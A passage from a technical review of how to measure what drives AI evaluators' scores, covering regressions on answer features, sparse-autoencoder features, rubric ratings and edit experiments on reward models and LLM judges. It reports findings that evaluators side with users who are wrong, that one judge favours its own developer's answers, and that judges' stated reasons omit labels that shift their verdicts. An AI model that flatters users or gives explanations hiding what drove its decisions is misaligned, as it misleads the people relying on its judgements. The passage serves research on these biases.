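Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges could learn from feedback, which make up most of Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. They argue that professionals seldom get such feedback in practice. The remaining studies covered 52 tasks, with 532 experts and 578 novices.

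They count the model as ahead in 42 of the 52 tasks, but the gains they list are somewhat less favourable, with 35 above zero, six at 0.00 and 11 below. The mean gain was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). It was 0.03 for experts (−0.07 to 0.10) and 0.12 for novices (0.03 to 0.20). So experts' models may have been no better than the experts, and the gain may not really differ between the two groups.

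The tasks differed too. Some of the largest gains came from students who estimated how long runners would take to finish a marathon, and several of the smallest came from weather forecasts. In the only study where experts and students did the same tasks, two experts and two students forecast temperature and rain, and the gain was 0.00 in all four cases.

At least one of the larger figures is hard to believe. Eight students who had seen interviews predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale with a validity of 0.23. The listed gain of 0.73 would give their models a validity of 0.96. Kaufmann and Wittmann note that Camerer's review gives a gain of 0.08 for the same study. With only eight judges, the study has little effect on the overall mean.

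Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error and similar flaws in the 44 tasks for which they had enough information. An unreliable criterion makes both judges and models look less accurate. If noise in the criterion lowers every correlation by a fifth, a judge with a true validity of 0.50 appears to have 0.40, and a model with 0.60 appears to have 0.48. The correction raises the model's advantage from 0.08 back to 0.10.

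Kaufmann and Wittmann's corrections raised the mean gain from 0.07 to 0.23. Noise in the criterion can't explain most of this increase, because it would have to lower every correlation by 70%. They corrected $G$, $R_e$ and the judges' validity separately and then recombined them, so the result depends heavily on how they did this. The corrected gains are 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices, both oddly lower than the overall gain. The order of the two groups is also reversed, but the correction didn't cause this, since the same method gives 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices without it. The evidence that models help is better than the evidence on how much they help or who benefits.

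*Judgmental Bootstrapping*, an earlier review by Armstrong (2001), found that models were more accurate than unaided experts in eight of eleven comparisons, less accurate in one, and tied in two. It calls the gains "generally substantial", which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 0.07. It recommends using models of judges in complex situations where the judgements are unreliable but have some validity and there are no good records of past outcomes.

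### Equal and random weights

A model of a judge could succeed because it captures what the judge knows about how much each cue matters. Like Goldberg, Dawes argued in 1971 that the regression keeps a judge's valid principles and removes the judge's inconsistency. To test this, he later compared the judges' weights with random weights.

He put all the cues on the same scale and reversed them where needed so that higher values should mean a higher outcome. He then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each dataset. The table, from Dawes's later paper, gives average validities for five studies. "Equal" means every cue had the same weight.

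| Prediction | Judges | Model of judge | Random | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by Oregon faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
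| Values of ellipses (Yntema and Torgerson) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights did better than the judges' weights in all five studies, and random weights did better on average in three. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) writes "I was wrong" about his earlier explanation. In most of these studies, the model's advantage over the judge seems to have come from consistently adding up sensible cues in the right direction. The ellipses study is the clearest exception, since the judges' weights were better than random ones.

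Moderate changes to the weights have little effect on the predictions. Suppose one formula gives the second of two cues twice the weight of the first, and another formula does the opposite. If the cues are uncorrelated, the two formulas' predictions still correlate at 0.80. If the cues correlate at 0.50, the predictions correlate at 0.93.

This makes it risky to treat a regression's weights as a judge's policy. In the second case, a judge who cares twice as much about lists as about length would give nearly the same scores as one with the opposite preference. A regression could predict both judges' scores well, but a researcher would need many answers to tell the judges apart. Dawes calls linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit so easily.

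A judge who knows only the direction of each cue, and not how much each one matters, can still have a high $G$. To check whether an AI evaluator has learned more than the directions, a researcher can compare the validity of its proxy part with that of random weights on the same features.

The result depends on getting each cue's direction right. If two cues are uncorrelated, predictions made by adding them are uncorrelated with predictions made by subtracting one from the other. The direction is usually obvious for psychiatric scales or school grades, but not for length or confident wording. Weller and Barkett's LLM lenders probably had many of the directions wrong, since their weights had almost no similarity to those for the recorded credit risks.

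### College advisers

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for valid residuals in experts' actions rather than their predictions. They used records from Georgia State University, where five advisers took part in a trial of closer support for students. An algorithm flagged students at risk, and the advisers decided what to do. One student, for example, had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together. The student's administrative record wouldn't have suggested the need for this.

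The researchers adapted ExpertTest by swapping advisers' actions between similar students instead of physicians' decisions between similar patients. Their data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings, in which advisers had recorded their actions from a list of 20. They paired students with similar administrative data in the same semester and checked whether the real actions were more closely related to the students' results than the swapped actions were.

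Five of the 20 actions passed. Working on a degree plan was associated with high grades that term, and recommending a timetable was associated with returning the next term. The other three, including asking a student to make an appointment, were associated with lower grades. Advisers may have called in students they could see were in trouble, so the lower grades don't show that these actions did harm.

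These five types made up 67% of the advisers' actions, a share Schechtman and colleagues describe as potentially "expertly targeted". It is an upper estimate for those types, because the test doesn't show that each action, or even most of them, drew on special knowledge. For example, a student who already intends to return is more likely to ask for a timetable, which would link timetables to returning even if the adviser knew nothing special. The researchers prove that data on features, actions and results can't establish whether advisers used such knowledge, because different causal explanations can produce the same data. They therefore also read the advisers' notes, which mention personal circumstances, money problems and career plans.

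The choice of features also affects this result. The researchers matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as school grades and test scores, but not on their later college grades. An adviser who discussed slow progress with a student after a bad term could pass the test by using grades already in the university's records. Adding the previous term's grades to the matched features might remove some of the apparent expertise.

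## Regressions of AI evaluators' scores on visible features and rubric ratings

Some early regressions on features of AI answers predicted the human choices that reward models learn from. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used named features of answers to predict which answer people had preferred. They found that people were more likely to prefer answers that agreed with the user's beliefs.

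A large weight on agreement with the user does not by itself show sycophancy, because users are often right. Suppose users' claims are correct in 80% of the examples, one answer in each pair agrees with the user, and the annotator cares only about accuracy. She will choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and a regression that includes agreement but not accuracy will give agreement a large weight. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which covers 41,787 examples from three preference datasets, therefore also classifies the user's claim as valid or invalid. Valid claims are more common in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset than in the Chatbot Arena votes, so the same weight on agreement would be more worrying in the Arena data.

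Weights also differ between groups of annotators. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly traits are associated with human choices, on a scale where positive values mean that people tend to prefer the answer with more of the trait. Verbosity scored 0.34 in the MultiPref dataset, 0.26 in PRISM, whose annotators discussed values and controversial topics, and 0.16 in arena votes. Politeness scored about 0.15 in both MultiPref and PRISM, and 0.01 in arena votes.

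### Features from sparse autoencoders

People had to think of each of these features, whereas *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to find features. An embedding model turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four can be active for any one pair. This restriction helps each feature represent a single recognisable difference between answers.

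The features have no names at first. An LLM reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second LLM applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those labels correlate with its actual values. Finally, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

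Here $z$ is the feature's value for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with people's choices when word counts are equal.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer. They also predicted the choices from all the features at once. This regression had an AUC of 67%, meaning that if we draw one random pair that $A$ won and one that $A$ lost, it gives $A$ the higher probability in the pair $A$ won 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a reward model trained on the same kind of data reached 77%. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, the regression explains about 9% of the variance in the choices, coded as 1 and 0, and the reward model explains about 21%.

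Some of the weights are large. At equal length, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher in the arena data, and refusing the user's request with one 31 points lower. In Community Alignment, a dataset of answers written to express diverse values, emphasis on sustainability was associated with a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

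A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability. Movva and colleagues showed how much one feature can matter when they reversed the labels of the 1,000 arena pairs in which people had most clearly preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels answered 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. One trained after the reversal answered 46.2% correctly.

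Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used the same method on LLM judges. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash chose between the answers in 27,734 pairs, which again excluded questions with one correct answer. The autoencoder's 32 features, 18 of which had reliable descriptions, predicted the three judges' choices with AUCs of 0.61, 0.65 and 0.66. By the same conversion as before, the features explain only 4% to 8% of the variance in those choices.

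The readable features leave at least 92% of the variance mostly unexplained, but much of it is predictable. Wedgwood and colleagues also trained a neural network on the judges' verdicts and took 32 features from inside it. Those features predicted the verdicts with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, which corresponds to about 28% to 33% of the variance, but at most six of them had a reliable description. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the improvement to nonlinear relations between the answers and the verdicts. The network also received the question, which the autoencoder did not, so some of the improvement may come from preferences that depend on what the user asked. Either way, a large part of these judges' residual is a systematic response to the text that nobody has yet described.

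The readable features show where judges and people differ. All three judges tended to prefer answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embrace uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. But in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people didn't, a feature for how answers handle harmful requests was active, so some of the apparent favouritism may be a preference about refusals.

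The differences were greatest on comments from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for academics. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users' preferences only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. On the academic forum, users tended to prefer short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 tended to prefer long, formal ones. If Reddit votes are the criterion, this is a real example of a $G$ that is probably below zero. But votes may not be a good criterion, since Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users also favour jokes and anecdotes over advice.

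Researchers can look for features in a reward model's internal states instead of in the text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does this and sorts the features by whether they align with human preferences. One feature that aligns with them responds to structured content about calculations, programming or mathematics. A wrong calculation can be structured too, so this description doesn't establish that the feature detects correct answers.

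### Features that language models propose

An LLM can also suggest features directly. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an LLM batches of examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. It runs every pattern on every example, keeps those that go with a label more often than chance would explain, and tests these again on held-out examples. Because the patterns are code, they can capture features that a list of words can't, such as "more than three bullet points".

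They ran this search on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark that labels answers as chosen or rejected. The table gives the clearest results for four of the benchmark's six subsets.

| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
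| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |

In the Focus subset, 82% of the answers with more than 300 words were rejected. The odds ratio implies that about 42% of the shorter answers were rejected. In a fifth subset, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe these results as known biases of reward models, but they related the patterns to the benchmark's own labels and didn't test a reward model. Their results therefore concern $R_e$, the link between features and the criterion. A reward model that scores long answers highly will lose points on Focus, and one that scores apologies highly will gain points on Safety.

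Some of the patterns are relevant to quality. The right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, and refusals often begin with an apology. In the sixth subset, the names of Harry Potter's school houses were associated with chosen answers, with an odds ratio of 3.6. The names may have been the correct answer to a question about the houses, though Ravuru and Srivastava call this pattern noise.

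Their work on ordinary text classifiers shows why a strong association isn't enough to conclude that a model uses a feature. In film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "excellent" were closely associated with the negative and positive labels. When an LLM removed such words but kept the reviewer's opinion the same, the classifier's predictions changed by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the 13 patterns they tested had a significant effect. The classifier apparently responded to the opinion, of which those words were only one sign. Similarly, a judge that rewards useful points will seem to reward length when longer answers contain more of them.

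In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, the judges themselves supply the features. Four small commercial LLMs each compared 2,000 pairs of school essays from each of two collections, with 100 essays per collection. For every pair, the judge named a winner and then listed the qualities in which the winner was ahead. Another LLM grouped these into shared qualities, such as control of the thesis. The researchers then fitted a choice model in which every essay has a score $S$ on each quality $k$:

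$$P(\text{first essay wins}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k (S_{1k} - S_{2k}) + \beta\Big)$$

The term $\beta$ accounts for any preference for the first or second position, which reached 2.6 for one judge. With two equally good essays, that judge would choose the same position 93% of the time. In a second equation, the probability that the judge mentions a quality increases with the winner's lead on that quality. The spread of the essays' scores on a quality then measures how much it matters to the judge.

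The researchers discarded unreliable qualities, which left 6 to 16 for each judge and collection. On the persuasive essays, the four judges gave almost the same importance to control of the thesis, with spreads from 0.94 to 1.01. They differed most on control of individual sentences, with spreads from 0.82 to 2.11.

On comparisons left out of the fitting, the model's squared error in predicting the winner was 72% to 85% smaller than if it had always predicted 50%. The named qualities may contribute little to this improvement. Each essay's score on each quality is fitted freely, so the sum of those scores can take whatever value fits the essay's wins and losses, just as a single overall score could. The result shows that the judges ranked the essays consistently. A fairer test of the qualities themselves is how well the essay scores predict which ones a judge mentions. On that test, the error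 was only 3% to 23% smaller than when assuming that each judge mentions each quality at a fixed rate.

The judges also gave their verdict before their reasons, under instructions not to count length as a quality. If a judge favoured long essays, that preference would have to appear under another name, such as the development of an argument. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all 16 planted qualities, while a strong LLM that read the whole set at once found 13. But length was nearly unrelated to quality in those letters by design.

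### Two results on rubric ratings

Many judging prompts contain a rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness and style on which the judge must rate a response before giving an overall verdict. Regressing the verdict on these ratings has the same form as regressing a score on word count. If the judge reaches its verdict by weighing the criteria, the ratings should explain most of the variation in its verdicts.

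In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tried this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Four judges compared models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judges rated each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave a verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Feuer and colleagues first fitted a weighted sum of the five ratings to the verdicts, then a more flexible formula that included squared ratings and products of two ratings. When a program couldn't find a rating in a judge's reply, it recorded a tie. The last column gives the average share of ratings filled in this way, which varied with the set-up for two of the judges.

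| Judge | Variance explained by weighted sum | Unexplained by flexible formula | Ratings not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 26% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 45% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 52% | 1–3% |
| QwQ-32B, without | 37–38% | 60–61% | 1–5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 71% | 8–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without | 7–10% | 87–91% | 13–21% |

In *What makes the whole?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Bhat and Varma had four models score summaries, dialogues and essays from four datasets, using three prompts. The models' ratings of individual traits explained 76% to 93% of the variance in their overall scores.

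Each judge's trait ratings seemed to add up to its overall score, but the relative importance of the traits differed from that in human ratings. Bhat and Varma ranked the traits by their implied importance for each judge and compared each ranking with the human one using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. $\tau$ ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. At 0.20, the judge and the humans put 60% of all pairs of traits in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

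### What could account for the gap

The choice of judges explains part of the gap between the studies. Feuer and colleagues used one rubric and one set of questions, yet the unexplained share ranged from 26% to about 90% across judges. GPT-4o-mini's ratings explained 74% of its verdicts, almost as much as the lowest figure in Bhat and Varma's study, so most of the gap comes from the other three judges, especially DeepSeek-R1-32B. Bhat and Varma, however, found that the rubric accounted for 17 times as much of the variation in how ratings combined as the choice of model did. These findings are compatible if none of their four models was as erratic as DeepSeek-R1-32B.

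Missing ratings explain some of DeepSeek-R1-32B's result. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow perfectly from its ratings, but a program replaces a random 20% of the sets of ratings with ties while still reading the verdicts correctly. If a tie is also the average rating, the regression will leave 20% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained share is higher if most answers lose to the baseline, because a tie then differs from the average rating. Even so, failure rates of 13% to 21% are unlikely to produce an unexplained share of nearly 90%.

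The prompt is another possible explanation. Feuer and colleagues told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular question. A judge that follows this instruction will use different weights for a coding question and a poem, but the regression has only one set of weights for all 500 questions. If a judge's verdicts depended only on correctness for half the questions and only on style for the other half, and the two ratings were uncorrelated, the regression would explain only 50% of the variance in the verdicts. Bhat and Varma's tasks were more uniform within each dataset, so a judge had less reason to change its weights from one summary to the next.

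The scales differed as well. A verdict on two answers can go wrong if the judge misreads either of them, which adds noise that a score for a single text doesn't have. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of Feuer and colleagues' unexplained variance is noise of this kind. The most direct test would be to have the same judges rate the same texts several times with each prompt.

### One impression behind all the ratings

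Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges hardly distinguished between the criteria. For most pairs, the rank correlation between the ratings was above 0.93. A judge that assessed style and correctness separately should sometimes find a well-written answer wrong.

One explanation is what psychologists call the halo effect. The judge forms a single overall impression of an answer and then gives ratings to match. Suppose each of five ratings, and the overall score too, is that impression plus some independent noise, so that any two of them have the same correlation $r$. The five ratings then explain a share of the overall score equal to

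$$R^2 = \frac{5r^2}{1+4r}$$

The ratings explain 92% of the variance in the overall score when $r$ is 0.93, and 76% when it is 0.80. Bhat and Varma's range of 76% to 93% is about what this judge would produce with a five-trait rubric, even though it never combined the ratings. A high share of variance explained therefore doesn't show whether a judge added up its ratings to reach a score or chose the score first and then rated the traits to match.

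The formula also makes Feuer and colleagues' results puzzling. If the correlations of 0.93 held for individual answers and the verdicts came from the same impression, the ratings should have explained about 92% of the verdicts. Changing the weights from question to question wouldn't explain the shortfall, because with ratings this similar it makes little difference which of them the judge uses. In the example with correctness and style, a correlation of 0.93 would reduce the unexplained share from 50% to 3.5%.

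The correlations most likely describe how the judges ranked whole models, after the noise in individual verdicts had averaged out. In that case, the halo effect is only one possible explanation for them. The models ranked included both OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and versions of GPT-4, so even five careful experts, each judging a different criterion, would probably put them in much the same order.

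Feuer and colleagues also found that the five ratings explain 99.8% of the differences between models after Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into a ranking. They argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. It may, but averaging hundreds of verdicts per model also removes noise, as averaging 29 psychologists' judgments did for Goldberg. Their sets also had at most a dozen models each, few enough that a formula with five weights would almost certainly fit well.

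High correlations, whatever their cause, make the weights unreliable. Length and list count are also correlated, so their weights have the same problem. Some of the disagreement Bhat and Varma found between judges and humans may therefore come from unstable weights.

Rubric ratings are also a poor substitute for the features in the lens model because they can depend on those features. A judge that favours long answers may give a long answer 8 out of 10 for correctness, style and everything else. The ratings will then explain its overall score perfectly, even though they all reflect length. Feuer and colleagues even tell the judge in their rubric that short answers "typically score higher on correctness". So regressing the overall score on rubric ratings doesn't split it into a proxy part and a judgement of quality that goes beyond superficial features.

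Asking for one rating at a time would keep the judge from copying its earlier ratings. When Feuer and colleagues did this, the scores changed considerably, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. The judge can still form the same impression each time. To find out whether its verdicts correlate with correctness, a researcher needs a measure of correctness that doesn't come from the judge.

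A correlation between the judge's scores and correctness would not show whether the judge responds to correctness or to something that accompanies it. Bhat and Varma tested this for their own judges by damaging one trait of a text at a time. They found that even when the ratings added up neatly to the overall score, the score did not necessarily respond to the damage.

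## Experiments that change one feature and hold the content fixed

A regression can't show whether an evaluator responds to a feature or to something that tends to come with it. An edit can, if it changes only that feature. The researcher takes an answer, makes a second version that differs only in, say, its use of bold text, and gives both versions to the evaluator. Averaged over many answers, the difference between the two scores is the effect of bold:

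$$\text{effect} = \text{average of } \big[\, r(\text{version with the feature}) - r(\text{version without it}) \,\big]$$

The effect measured by editing can have the opposite sign from a regression coefficient. Suppose a judge adds two points for a correct answer and takes off half a point for bold text. In the researcher's sample, 80% of the answers with bold are correct, but only 40% of those without. Answers with bold then gain $2 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 1.1$ points on average, and answers without bold gain 0.8. A regression of score on bold gives a coefficient of +0.3, while editing only the bold gives an effect of −0.5. Adding correctness to the regression would solve the problem, but only if the researcher has measured it.

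Something similar happens with a real reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues had an LLM lengthen correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, and found that several recent reward models, including this one, penalised the longer versions. But on the answers in RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rise with length (correlation 0.27). The longer answers there may have other qualities that the model rewards, although the two sets of questions also differ.

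Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, proved that judges' scores alone can't settle such questions, however many scores there are. In a simple case, one judge scores only on quality and another only on length, and quality and length are unrelated in the sample. If the judges switched roles, the scores would have the same distribution. Lengthening the answers without changing their quality reveals which judge is which, because only the length judge's scores change. The proof assumes that the researcher has no measured features or grades. In practice, the edits need to avoid unwanted changes, which add an error that matters more when the feature's own effect is small.

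### Comparing rewrites with rewrites of rewrites

A program can remove bold markup without changing any words, but to change length, tone or jargon, researchers usually ask an LLM to rewrite the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats LLM rewrites as approximations of ideal counterfactual texts, which it calls intractable. An LLM asked to make a review more cheerful may also correct its spelling or tidy its formatting, and the evaluator's score may change because of those edits rather than the tone.

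In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this by rewriting twice. They tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos.

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
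| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

Typos cause the two-point difference between the original and the rewrite, but comparing the two makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score. RATE instead compares the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. GPT-4o has cleaned up both, and the difference is zero. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from comparing the two groups of reviews fell further below zero, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero.

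The correction assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the feature's own effect. One of the rewrites that Reber and colleagues print seems to break the first assumption. Asked to make a positive sentence negative, GPT-4o changed vegetables that "are popular choices" to "unpopular choices". When it made the sentence positive again, it called them "unique and exciting options". The reward was 0.109 for the original, 0.090 for the negative version and 0.107 for the second rewrite. The negative version reverses a factual claim as well as the tone, and the second rewrite doesn't, so the effect of reversing the claim can't cancel. RATE's difference of 0.017 between the two rewrites includes that effect as well as the effect of tone.

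Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with RATE than with simple comparisons on the reward models they tested, and they suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of those comparisons. That may be too strong as a general conclusion, because the effect of length depends on which words the rewriter adds. Their instruction was only to make the text longer and change nothing else, so the rewriter could add either padding or useful detail.

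### Where evaluators and people part ways

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewriting to compare evaluators with people on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 100 questions, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The evaluators were four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

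The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it roughly as often. The reward models chose the version that agreed with the user about as often as people did, or slightly less often. The LLM judges chose that version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

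The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Unrelated choices would disagree about 48% of the time, given how often the models and people each favored jargon. So the models' choices give no sign that they could tell where jargon was out of place, even though their 47.5% rate might suggest neutrality.

People's choices also differ between ordinary data and edited pairs. In the Skywork training data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Plausibly, jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, and readers don't like it for its own sake. The questions and annotators also differed, and Bharadwaj and colleagues think that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable.

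The vagueness pairs don't really hold the content fixed, because the rewriting instructions called for a broad overview without much detail in one version and more depth on a single aspect in the other. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. This preference is better described as a mistake about substance than as a response to surface form. Three of the researchers made the human judgements for these pairs, because many of the questions needed specialist knowledge.

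To reduce the preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer in training pairs where neither answer had it. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, so the feature appeared only in answers the models had to score lower. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
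|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The training clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For length, it brought how often the models chose the longer response closer to how often people do, but it may not have improved the choices on individual pairs. The models had not favoured lists or agreement more than people did, so there was little to correct, and the training may have overcorrected. A developer who runs this procedure on every suspected bias without first checking what people prefer could easily make a reward model worse.

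### Agreement with right and wrong users

It matters whether the user is right, so Fein and colleagues tested five reward models with both correct and incorrect suggestions from the user. They took questions with several answer options and kept only those on which the reward model scored the correct option highest. Without this filter, a model that couldn't identify the correct answer might reasonably favor the suggestion of a user who seemed to know it. They then added the user's suggestion to the prompt and scored the options again.

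| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A model that always sided with the user would have 100% in both columns, and one that always kept its original choice would have 0% and 100%. AllenAI-Llama-8B looks best when the user is right, but it also gave up the correct answer for most users who were wrong.

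DeBERTa, an older and weaker model, chose the correct option only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, even though it had ranked that option first on every one of these questions. Lucky guesses may partly explain this. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and those questions pass the filter although the model doesn't know the answer. The filter is therefore more informative for strong models than for weak ones.

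Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the preference for agreement from the models' internal states. They estimated the direction in which those states shift when an answer agrees with the user, and subtracted it. They couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong this way without also reducing agreement with those who were right or introducing some other drawback. Agreement seems to be too closely tied to useful information in these models to remove separately.

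In the same team's test of confident wording, the models' accuracy in choosing correct answers over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answers began with a hedge. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge, although expressing doubt is more appropriate when the answer is wrong.

### Labels that shift verdicts but not explanations

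A judge that could report which features it used would save a lot of work. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) added labels below the answers to test whether judges can do this. The answers stay the same, which avoids the problems with rewriting them. For example, a judge reads two answers, followed by labels dating Response 1 to 2025 and Response 2 to 1950. The researchers then swap the labels and ask again. If the judge picks the first response 65% of the time when it has the newer date and 35% when it has the older one, the shift is 30 points.

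Six LLM judges had to compare 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories, giving a verdict followed by a brief reason. The labels concerned the date, the source, and the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity. The table shows some of the more striking results.

| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
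| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 / 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Human / LLM | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 / 1950 | Explanations | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated / uneducated | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 / 1950 | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black / white author | Explanations | −3 | 46% |

On average, the labels shifted verdicts by 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations, but the judges mentioned them in only 2% and 10% of their reasons, respectively. Gender labels had little effect, shifting verdicts by −6 to +4 points, and no judge mentioned them. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which used the same two measures, found that date and source labels shifted verdicts and that no judge mentioned them in its reasons.

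The last row of the table shows the opposite error. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed its verdicts. Someone relying on these explanations to find the judge's biases would have reported an ethnicity bias that had almost no effect on the verdicts and missed most of the preference for stories by educated authors.

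The set-up may have discouraged the judges from mentioning the labels. The prompt told them to consider correctness and clarity, and asked for only a short reason. They also had to write the verdict first, so the reason could not have affected it. And a label is sometimes relevant, since it can be sensible to trust a recent answer on a scientific question. Even so, the reasons are not a reliable list of what the judges relied on, though they can suggest features to test. The same is true of the qualities that essay judges named in the choice-model study.

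*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require trusting the judge's explanation. The researcher keeps the texts fixed, changes the irrelevant cues, and checks that neither the verdict nor the explanation changes. A judge that passes can still be wrong about the texts, and the test covers only the cues the researcher thought to vary.

### Testing an explanation by editing

An explanation of a score implies how edits to the answer should change that score. If a reward model scores one answer above another because the first is more direct, then making the second more direct should raise its score, and making the first less direct should lower its score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both predictions to check explanations written by a language model, then trains that model to write explanations that pass.

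In tests on three reward models, explanations written by GPT-4o passed both checks 35% to 38% of the time. Those from the trained explainers, which were much smaller models, passed both 38% to 48% of the time. Even after training on the results of such edits, most of their explanations failed at least one check.

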